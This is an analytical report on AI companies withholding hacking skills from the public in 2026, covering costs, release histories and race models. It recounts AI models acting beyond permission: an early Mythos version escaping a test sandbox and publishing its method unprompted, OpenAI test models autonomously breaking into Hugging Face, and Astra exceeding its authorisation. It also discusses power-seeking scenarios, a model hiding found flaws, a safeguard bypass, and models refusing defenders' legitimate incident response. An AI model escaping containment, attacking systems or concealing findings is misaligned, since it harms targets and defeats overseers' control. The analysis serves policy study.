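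Gating could keep nearly all the security work, because the firms that do it could apply for approval, but it would have other costs. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief. If our invented product sent 5% of its sessions to a weaker model that kept 60% of their value, it would lose 2. Filters and checks also use computing power. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure. If the invented product spends the same share and its checks add 5% to that bill, they cost another 2.75. The total of 4.75 is more than the narrow removal costs, even before paying anyone to review applications, so gating isn't always cheaper, although companies tend to prefer it.

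All these calculations leave out people who aren't customers. When a security firm finds a flaw in widely used software, everybody who uses the software is safer. If the 4 of security work brings benefits of 10 to other people, they lose 7.5 when three quarters of it is withheld, nearly twice what the company loses. The loss from restricting hacking skills can therefore look small to the company that imposes the restrictions and large to everyone defending a network.

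### Weighing the harm prevented against the use lost

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a way to compare what a restriction prevents with what it costs. They point out that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also gets in the way of good ones, and call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They calculate it by multiplying two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

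Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses / average effect on the uses)

The Value Ratio is the total harm divided by the total benefit before any restriction. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of that harm the restriction prevents divided by the share of that benefit it removes. Their product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, ignoring the cost of running it.

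Suppose people use a model's hacking skill a million times for good purposes, each worth $1, and 100 times for bad ones, each doing $5,000 of harm. The Value Ratio, harm divided by benefit, is 0.5, so the skill does more good than harm. A filter that blocks 80% of the bad uses and 20% of the good ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 4. It prevents $400,000 of harm and loses $200,000 of useful work, a tradeoff of 2. Removing the skill blocks every use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1. That prevents $500,000 of harm but loses $1 million of useful work, a tradeoff of 0.5.

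Anderljung and Hazell regard restrictions on capabilities as blunt because they apply before anyone knows what a person will do with an answer. A question about the best way into a network might come from a criminal or from the person paid to protect it. Society usually deals with such problems by punishing crimes after they happen. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict capabilities when later measures aren't good enough, when the harm is very large, or when a restriction barely affects ordinary use.

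Drug design comes close to meeting all of these conditions. In 2021 two researchers reversed a drug-discovery program's preference for safe molecules, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 toxic ones. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such programs only through an online service that blocks results above a certain toxicity, with an approval process for scientists working on countermeasures. Most drug developers would lose little, because they don't want very poisonous molecules. Restricting a model's ability to write fraudulent emails aimed at one particular person would block much more legitimate use, because those emails look like marketing.

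A restriction can also make a product more useful. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, and few would want to use email then. Similarly, a bank might let an AI agent into its network only if the agent could not hack. Revenue from such customers would offset some of the losses above, though nobody seems to have estimated how much.

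### When the worry is the system itself

Anderljung and Hazell count only intentional harm as misuse, so power-seeking falls outside their definition. Their ratios can still help, but with different inputs.

The harm is now the chance of one enormous loss, which nobody knows, rather than an average over many small misuses that somebody could count. Suppose the invented product earns $10 billion a year, so that the narrow restriction costs $392 million and the broad one $2 billion. Suppose also that each year the system has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If the narrow restriction halves that chance, it saves $500 million, which is more than it costs. The broad one would save $900 million by cutting the chance by 90%, which is less than half its cost.

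If the chance is instead one in 1,000, the narrow restriction saves $5 billion and the broad one saves $9 billion, so the broad one is worth its extra $1.6 billion. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts might put the chance at one in a million, and then neither restriction would pay for itself as a protection against power-seeking. Whether a restriction is worth its cost therefore depends on how likely power-seeking is, which usage data will not settle.

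When a system acts without a request, a filter on customers' requests has a Targetedness Ratio close to zero, because it does little to stop the system while annoying just as many customers. Removing the skill still works in that case, and a developer can target the removal better by cutting more precisely.

Waiting to respond also becomes less attractive. Police can arrest a thief after a theft, but a system that has gained enough power could prevent anyone from responding. In this respect, Anderljung and Hazell's conditions favour acting early more strongly for power-seeking than for most misuse.

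The value of approval schemes depends the most on whether the danger is misuse or a misaligned model. If it is misuse, approving honest security firms recovers most of the value of the withheld work and adds very little danger. But approval doesn't restrain a misaligned model, so each newly approved firm gives the model another network in which to use the skill.

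## What happened when companies withheld hacking skills from the public?

AI companies began approving security firms in this way in 2026, when they became worried about how good their models were at hacking. Hacking is the first power-conferring skill anyone has tried to withhold on a large scale, and almost all the restrictions were gates.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

The usual precedent is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce convincing fake news, then released larger versions in stages from May and the full model in November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because people could already get similar models elsewhere. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release achieved little because others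 could easily repeat the work, though it might set a useful example. For the next seven years, companies mostly released their models with safeguards.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, got access for defensive work, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

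Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so Anthropic withheld everything else it could do along with its hacking skills. Even a chemist with no interest in computer security could not use it. The public also lost its help with any ordinary work that it would have done better than the models on sale.

### Restricting answers instead of models

A week later OpenAI announced a narrower restriction. The public could already use GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had trained to refuse some requests about hacking. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less and has extra training for security work, such as examining a program without its source code. Only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. But OpenAI did not think it should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves," so it also planned to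 relax the safeguards on its ordinary models for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams who had proved their identity.

The public therefore kept GPT-5.4 for everything except some security work. OpenAI followed it with GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, and by then the restrictions made a great difference. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 1.5%. The version for defenders who had passed OpenAI's checks, offered through a programme called Daybreak Blue, answered only 2%.

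In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later, it put Claude Fable 5 on public sale with filters that block many security requests. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

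### The June restrictions

Three days after that release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer. The government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

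The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders also criticized the order. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, who said that almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for it.

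On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls. For a few days, approved defenders could use Mythos 5, but nobody could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the episode continued to inconvenience customers after the order had ended.

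Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, OpenAI also limited it, at the government's request, to about 20 customers whom officials had approved. The company called this temporary and said it should not become the normal way to release models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding company by company who could have the newest AI, with no law or process to guide them.

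### From September onwards

On September 1, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reserved Astra's full hacking skills for a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure.

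Everyone else gets a version that refuses more. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round its safeguards on hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In the other tests, Sol answered only 1.5% of advanced requests. The two sets of tests are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that safeguards can block nearly all plain requests and still let through many attempts to trick them.

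On September 30, Google joined the other companies and said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) does not single out hacking as the reason, and the restriction is too recent to tell us much about its effects.

Since October 6, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access to its most capable models. Six months earlier, Anthropic had turned away everyone except about 50 organisations. Individuals with a paid account and a passport can now apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Only organisations can apply for the next level, which allows up to 75 users to carry out authorised attacks on systems to test them. The highest level allows up to 25 users to test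 systems such as power grids, and the US government helps to review the applications.

| Case | What was withheld | From whom | For how long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | The full-sized model | The public | Nine months | Apparently small |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The whole model | All but about 50 organisations, later about 200 | No general release, but its successor went on sale, with filters, after nine weeks | Excluded defenders and all other customers used weaker models |
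| GPT-5.4-Cyber (April) | A version that refuses less | Anyone OpenAI had not vetted | Its successor, also restricted, came after three weeks | Identity checks and some limits on privacy |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Both models | Foreign nationals by law, all customers in practice | About two weeks for some Mythos users, nearly three for Fable | Sudden loss of service, then more false alarms |
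| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The whole model | All but about 20 customers | OpenAI expected it to last weeks | Delayed access |
| Astra (September) | Its advanced hacking skills | All but a small group of testers | No fixed end | Probable refusals of legitimate security work |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | The whole model | The public | No fixed end | Not yet known |

### What defenders gained

Early access helped defenders. By late May, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two Firefox versions earlier. A bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

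Repairs went more slowly. Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Based on a sample checked by security firms, Anthropic estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before the details become public. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

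In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. They were repairing their own code, which is quicker than waiting for a volunteer, and their flaws may have been less serious. Still, this suggests that many defenders needed people to make repairs more than they needed the skill Anthropic was withholding.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that Anthropic asks people to trust figures without seeing the details. His first point fits Anthropic's finding that many models could spot the flaws in Amazon's report. Mythos Preview's advantage over earlier Claude models was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

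The security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's public records five months into the project. Anthropic claimed that maintainers had fixed 421 of the flaws it reported, but the main record listed at most 159 official identifiers for them. Although not every repair gets an identifier, in May 65 of the 75 serious flaws that maintainers had fixed came with a public advisory. At that rate, 421 repairs would have produced about 365 advisories. Perhaps later repairs were mostly to minor flaws, which tend to be documented less. VulnCheck suspects careless record-keeping but still thinks such AI tools are very useful for finding flaws.

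### What everyone else lost

Defenders outside the programme had to wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By early June, about 200 had it or were about to get it. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of those had them. Fable 5 was a poor substitute because Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many security requests that were probably harmless.

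The June order also hurt customers outside security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among both cybersecurity and tech customers. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would have done far more damage.

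Some customers also lost privacy. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it acknowledges that this has real drawbacks.

In July, Anthropic's safeguards hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, while it was responding to a cyberattack. AI models that OpenAI was testing had broken into the company. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the attack, but they refused to help, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead. The safeguards did not hinder the attacker, which was not using Anthropic's models.

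No company seems to have published an estimate of the sales it lost by withholding hacking skills. Companies' subsidies give some idea of what they are willing to spend. OpenAI now advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, though honouring them will probably cost it less than that.

Both companies are trying to reduce the loss by giving defenders the models' findings without direct access to the models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service, available since August to businesses that subscribe to Claude, in which Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask it for anything else. OpenAI lets approved security firms use its models on their clients' behalf. Many more organisations can benefit this way, though an independent researcher investigating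 an unusual problem may still need to use the model directly.

### How soon did comparable models appear?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI later found that both models were well above the earlier trend in hacking ability. By September, OpenAI was describing Astra in much the same terms Anthropic had used for Mythos Preview five months earlier.

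These models had safeguards too. Anthropic feared that somebody would release a comparable model without safeguards, and in June 2026 it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. That means December 2026 at the earliest, so it is too soon to judge the forecast. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the security flaws described in Amazon's report, but these were easy to find, so this doesn't show that it matches Mythos.

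Models similar to GPT-2 also appeared quickly in 2019, but they did not cause the harm that OpenAI had feared. That history is a poor guide to 2026, when the companies could point to real flaws in widely used software, so the danger of a rival's release seems much better established than it did in 2019.

### Does restricting the model miss the point?

Riegler and colleagues, whose small model became good at finding flaws when they gave it handmade tools, argue that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient. An attacker who cannot get Mythos can build better software around a publicly available model. OpenAI similarly noted in April that people were getting more and more hacking skill out of existing models by running them for longer inside sophisticated software, and said that safeguards therefore could not wait for some future level of capability.

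But this substitute for a better model requires computing power and expertise. The AgentFlow system, which found ten previously unknown flaws in a browser, ran on 192 specialised processors for a week. Riegler and colleagues also built a good deal of human expertise into their tools. The same software would presumably find more flaws with a stronger model. Restricting the model therefore seems to make an attack more expensive, which deters some attackers but not a wealthy government.

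Riegler and colleagues also doubt that anyone is measuring the danger properly. They used a group of small models to attack the safeguards of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, 225 times each. An AI judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read those responses and found nothing an attacker could act on. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 61% as successful and the researcher counted 46%. Only one person read the responses, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but three automated graders using a stricter published test also found GPT-4o much more harmful than Claude.

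This matters for the June order because the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was and had no agreed scale to settle it. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed one that scores a method of getting round safeguards on four things: how much skill it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A method that only reveals what a public model already does would score zero. On Anthropic's account of the facts, Amazon's method would probably have scored zero or close to it.

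Riegler and colleagues propose making whoever builds the software around a model responsible for assessing what the whole system can do. They point out that current regulation does not clearly cover these developers. This requirement would do little to stop criminals, who will not comply, but it could affect companies that sell hacking tools.

The main reply is that delaying a release gives defenders time to repair important software before attackers can cheaply search it for flaws, as Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* explains. On this argument, a temporary restriction is enough, even though others will eventually get the skill.

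The value of the extra time depends on how fast people fix flaws. If they fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 53% are left after six months. If they fix 20% a month, 51% are left after three months. Funding repairs can therefore help as much as a longer delay, which is a good argument for Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security.

So far the repairs seem slow. Even if all 421 fixes that Anthropic claimed were for serious flaws, they would cover about one in nine of the 3,900 serious flaws it estimated in May. That count excludes flaws the partners fixed in their own products, which may be much more numerous. But people also have to install each fix, and until they do, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations expect attackers using AI to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

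### What the cases show about power-seeking

All of these restrictions left the hacking skill in the models. The later pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are also one model with different safeguards, according to the blogger George Liu in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Such restrictions can have little to do with power-seeking. The June order, for example, restricted use by nationality and did not forbid Anthropic's American staff to keep using the models.

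Anthropic was partly concerned about the model's own conduct when it withheld Mythos Preview. Understanding AI mentions a risk that ordinary users could set off the model's hacking skills by accident, especially in a tool such as Claude Code, which can act on a person's own computer. Researchers had already tested an early version by asking it to try to escape from a closed environment and send one of them a message. It succeeded, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites.

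The attack on Hugging Face was more serious because the target was a real company that had not agreed to take part. The models planned and carried out the attack by themselves, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version answered 1.5% of advanced security requests, so restricting customers' access to the skill had not stopped the model from using it.

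In both incidents, models used a withheld skill in ways nobody had permitted, which a power-seeking system would also have to do. Neither incident shows that a model was trying to gain lasting power. Both happened during tests, and breaking into one company is very different from keeping control of anything.

OpenAI responded mainly by changing the models' circumstances. It paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. It also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack. This is the closest any of these cases came to removing a capability, though OpenAI removed the whole model.

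OpenAI also reports that Astra is much less inclined than Sol to bypass restrictions or attack targets left out as bait. But Astra is also a better hacker. If a new model is half as likely as the old one to attempt a break-in but three times as likely to succeed when it tries, successful break-ins would be one and a half times as common. Anthropic has compared Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a beginner but takes people to more dangerous places.

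Limiting a release reduces the number of places where a misaligned model could act, but the places that remain are the ones where it could do the most harm. Anthropic chose Glasswing's new partners because an attack on their software could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. The highest level of its new programme is for testing systems such as power grids and transfers between banks.

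Most of the programme's entry requirements, such as proof of identity and background checks on staff, concern the applicant, but a few would also restrain the model. Organisations that test systems by attacking them must control which outside networks their computers can reach, and a person must approve each repair that Mythos 5 suggests through Claude's scanning service. Developers could extend such measures without giving up much useful work, because an honest tester rarely needs the model to contact a system that the client didn't list.

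The repairs may be the most useful protection to come out of these restrictions. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw in Firefox, neither a thief nor a misaligned model can exploit it, even if it has the skill. The repairs help less if a misaligned model searched for the flaws, since it could leave some of those it found out of its report.

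## Can anyone afford to withhold skills that rivals will supply?

Withholding hacking skills gives people time to fix flaws only while nobody else offers the same skills freely. The earlier estimates of the losses from a restriction included the work that customers could no longer do, but a developer with competitors may lose the customers as well. If a rival then supplies the skill, the world is in much the same danger, even though the restricted model is safer.

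### The scaling objection

Carlsmith raises this problem for every strategy that relies on limiting an AI system's capabilities. Developers have strong incentives to make the best systems more capable, so a strategy that works only up to some level of ability risks becoming obsolete once the best systems pass that level.

The restriction may stop working. Rathi and Radford warned that a filter that keeps a small model from learning a skill might not keep a larger one from working it out. The restriction may also keep working, but in a model that hardly anyone uses. If a company removes hacking from its 2026 model and most customers have moved to a rival's better model by 2028, the old model is still as safe, but its restriction no longer protects many people.

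The objection seems weakest for narrow knowledge, such as facts about dangerous pathogens. A developer could leave those out of every new model for years, and few customers would notice. The objection is much stronger for hacking, which tends to improve along with programming, so limiting it may eventually limit the programming product that earns most of the money.

Carlsmith replies that a restriction may only need to last until something better replaces it. Developers could use fairly advanced but restricted systems, perhaps specialised ones or ones that do not plan, to invent safety methods for more capable systems. For example, a model without hacking or persuasion skills might help researchers learn to read other models' objectives. He thinks people will probably have to automate safety research anyway as AI development becomes automated.

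He also admits that this might not work. The restricted systems may not be able to solve the problem either. Their developers might then build more capable systems, which might also fail, and so on until the developers reach or pass the limit of what they can control. Research on AI safety is also largely AI research, one of the skills that could give a system the most power. A developer must therefore either remove this skill and lose the system's help, or keep it and supervise the system closely. Either way, the plan needs time, and rivals partly determine how much is available.

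### Why caution gives way

A developer gets most of the profit from a risky system but bears only part of the harm. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters suffer only part of the damage they cause. He notes one important difference: an AI catastrophe could quickly hurt the people who caused it and their families. But a single release may add very little to the total risk, so each decision can look reasonable. If 50 releases each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

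The number of developers matters for a similar reason. Once a few companies can build a dangerous system, others will learn how, and they will differ in how careful they are. If each company has an independent 95% chance of withholding a skill, the chance that all of them withhold it is about 60% with ten companies and about 36% with twenty. Carlsmith adds that companies that spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, so the least careful ones could end up with the most powerful systems. But careful organisations often have more money and better staff.

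He illustrates the pressure with an analogy in which scientists engineer chimpanzees much more intelligent than people, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps can design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies, but they do not care about helping people and would seize power if it got them more food. When a pandemic begins, people face strong pressure to ask the chimps for a vaccine. Then a candidate uses them to win a Senate race, and candidates who refuse to use them lose. Even if the chimps cooperate at first, people rely on them in more and more places, and sooner or later some of the chimps find an opportunity to take power.

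The analogy is useful for showing how a gate can widen through exceptions that each have a good reason. It is less persuasive as an argument against removing skills. A chimp that could design vaccines but knew nothing about elections would still help in the pandemic, and nobody could hire it to win a Senate race. Whether developers can build such an AI depends on how separable the skills are, which varies by skill.

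Carlsmith does not think competitive pressure always overrides safety. Drug companies compete fiercely too, but regulation, lawsuits and customers' demands have kept them from undercutting one another on safety. Accidents can also be expensive, as when the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

### A game between two developers

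A simple game with invented payoffs shows when withholding can survive competition. Developers A and B each decide whether to sell a model with a dangerous skill. If they make the same choice, each earns 100. If only one sells the skill, it takes 20 of its rival's income but spends 10 to win the customers, so it earns 110 and the rival earns 80. Each model with the skill also reduces both developers' expected payoffs by L, through accidents, lawsuits or a small chance of catastrophe. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

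| | B withholds | B supplies |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 100, 100 | 80 − L, 110 − L |
| **A supplies** | 110 − L, 80 − L | 100 − 2L, 100 − 2L |

If L is 5, A does better by supplying the skill whether or not B does. A gets 105 instead of 100 if B withholds it, and 90 instead of 75 if B supplies it. The same is true of B, so both supply the skill and each ends up with 90, although each would have had 100 if both had withheld it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so withholding is not stable.

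If L is 25, A does better by withholding the skill regardless of what B does, so nobody needs a law or an agreement. When L is between 10 and 20, A does better by matching B's choice. A should withhold if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to withhold when L is 15, or at least 80% likely when L is 12. In this range, reliable evidence that the other side is withholding could be enough to keep both from supplying the skill.

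The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, so that harm does not affect either developer's choice. A government could change that by fining developers that supply the skill. When L is 5, a fine above 5 means that neither developer gains by supplying while the other withholds, and a fine above 15 makes withholding the better choice even if the rival supplies.

Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose L is 5, the developers choose again every quarter, and B will supply the skill forever once it discovers that A has cheated. If A values each quarter at 80% of the one before, A gains by cheating if B takes five quarters to find out, but not if B takes four. B would soon notice if A sold the skill publicly, but might never notice if A used it only for its own research.

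### A race with one winner

The threat of later retaliation has little effect if the first company to succeed wins everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this case as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

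A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ, the leader's safety level is

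s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1

If the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It gains from doing so if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), its expected payoff if the leader wins, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team therefore has a reason to take the risk whenever the leader's safety level is above Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without giving the second team that reason, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could choose complete safety.

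The leader's advantage shrinks as more teams compete. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety it must give up to win. This complicates the case for inspections. In the two-developer game, knowing what a rival has chosen to withhold helps, but inspectors who can find that out may also learn how far ahead the rival is.

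The model assumes that there is only one prize, that every gain in safety reduces speed, and that no government intervenes. Withholding a skill fits these assumptions only when that skill would have helped the developer win. A company slows down a lot if it stops using its own models for AI research, but hardly at all if it removes pathogen knowledge. Carlsmith cautions that abstract games differ from the mess of real politics.

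### How much time does withholding buy?

A developer that withholds a skill alone delays it only until the next developer supplies it. The leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to Anthropic's Dario Amodei in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On these figures, a company with a three-month lead could keep a skill off the market for about three months, and all the leading US companies together might keep it off for six months to a year.

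Amodei has a stake in how people see this race. In hacking, rivals may need even less than three months to catch up, since GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks. They can also catch up faster by stealing a model or training their own on its answers.

Open-weight models limit withholding more firmly, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals and filters, and nobody can recall the copies. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once an open-weight model has a skill, suppressing or gating that skill in other models mainly inconveniences people who cannot run a large model themselves. Chinese developers have published several of the strongest open-weight models, so six to twelve months is a rough guide to how far open-weight models lag, too.

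The extra time helps only if people use it well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or other dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. No company acting alone could provide that much time by withholding a skill.

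### Whom does a restriction delay?

A restriction delays some people much more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for a company deciding how to release a dangerous model it already has. Spies, organised criminals and rich competitors can steal the model, copy it by training on its answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model instead. The volunteers and small organisations that defend much of the world's software usually cannot. Amateur attackers use whatever is easy to get.

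If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Releasing the model therefore increases the group's expected capability by

q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group. With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 17. After a year, the attackers have a 61% chance of having one, compared with 50% for the defenders. Amateurs have almost no chance. So the restriction delays amateurs most and sophisticated attackers least, with the defenders in between. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, the restriction does nothing to its skill and may only take tools away from defenders.

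This does not mean that the company should publish the model. An attacker may get more use out of it than a defender, and a great many amateurs may do more harm than a few spies. Commey compares four policies:

- controlled access, which is a form of gating
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate release of the parameters with safeguards that an expert could remove
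- immediate release with hardly any safeguards

With the illustrative values, early access for defenders does best, followed closely by immediate release with safeguards. When Commey varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations, release with safeguards was best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with few safeguards in 6.8%. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when the inputs could vary only a little, and in 32.3% when they could vary widely. The ranking of policies therefore depends on guesses about the inputs, and the result about who gets delayed is more useful.

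The model also gives the chance that a group of defenders with early access will protect itself before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

Chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the head start in years. With Commey's values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, a head start of six weeks gives a 24% chance of success, six months gives 60%, and an unlimited head start gives only 72%. After the first few months, putting protection in place faster helps more than extending the head start.

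Commey considers only human attackers. Gating would not delay a misaligned model inside the company at all, because the model doesn't need a substitute for its own skill. Commey also assumes the company already has the dangerous skill, and so doesn't assess removing it. A developer that removed the skill before publishing a model would not give that skill to amateurs or to copies of the model, although sophisticated attackers could still find it elsewhere.

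### What developers have done under pressure

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This makes some sense, because a company without a lead gains very little time by pausing. But in a close race every company could make the same argument, and then none would pause.

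In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The decision is more relevant to power-seeking than most restrictions on customers because it responded to the model's own conduct. It may also have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because few businesses want a model that exceeds its instructions. But cancelling a public release does not remove any skills from the company's own copy.

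On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the delay among several voluntary measures. Some coverage confused it with a delayed release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on separate decisions to pause the general release of some new models and to limit the use of another inside the company. An untrained model has no skills to misuse, so postponing pretraining is the closest of these measures to removing skills, though the effect is only temporary.

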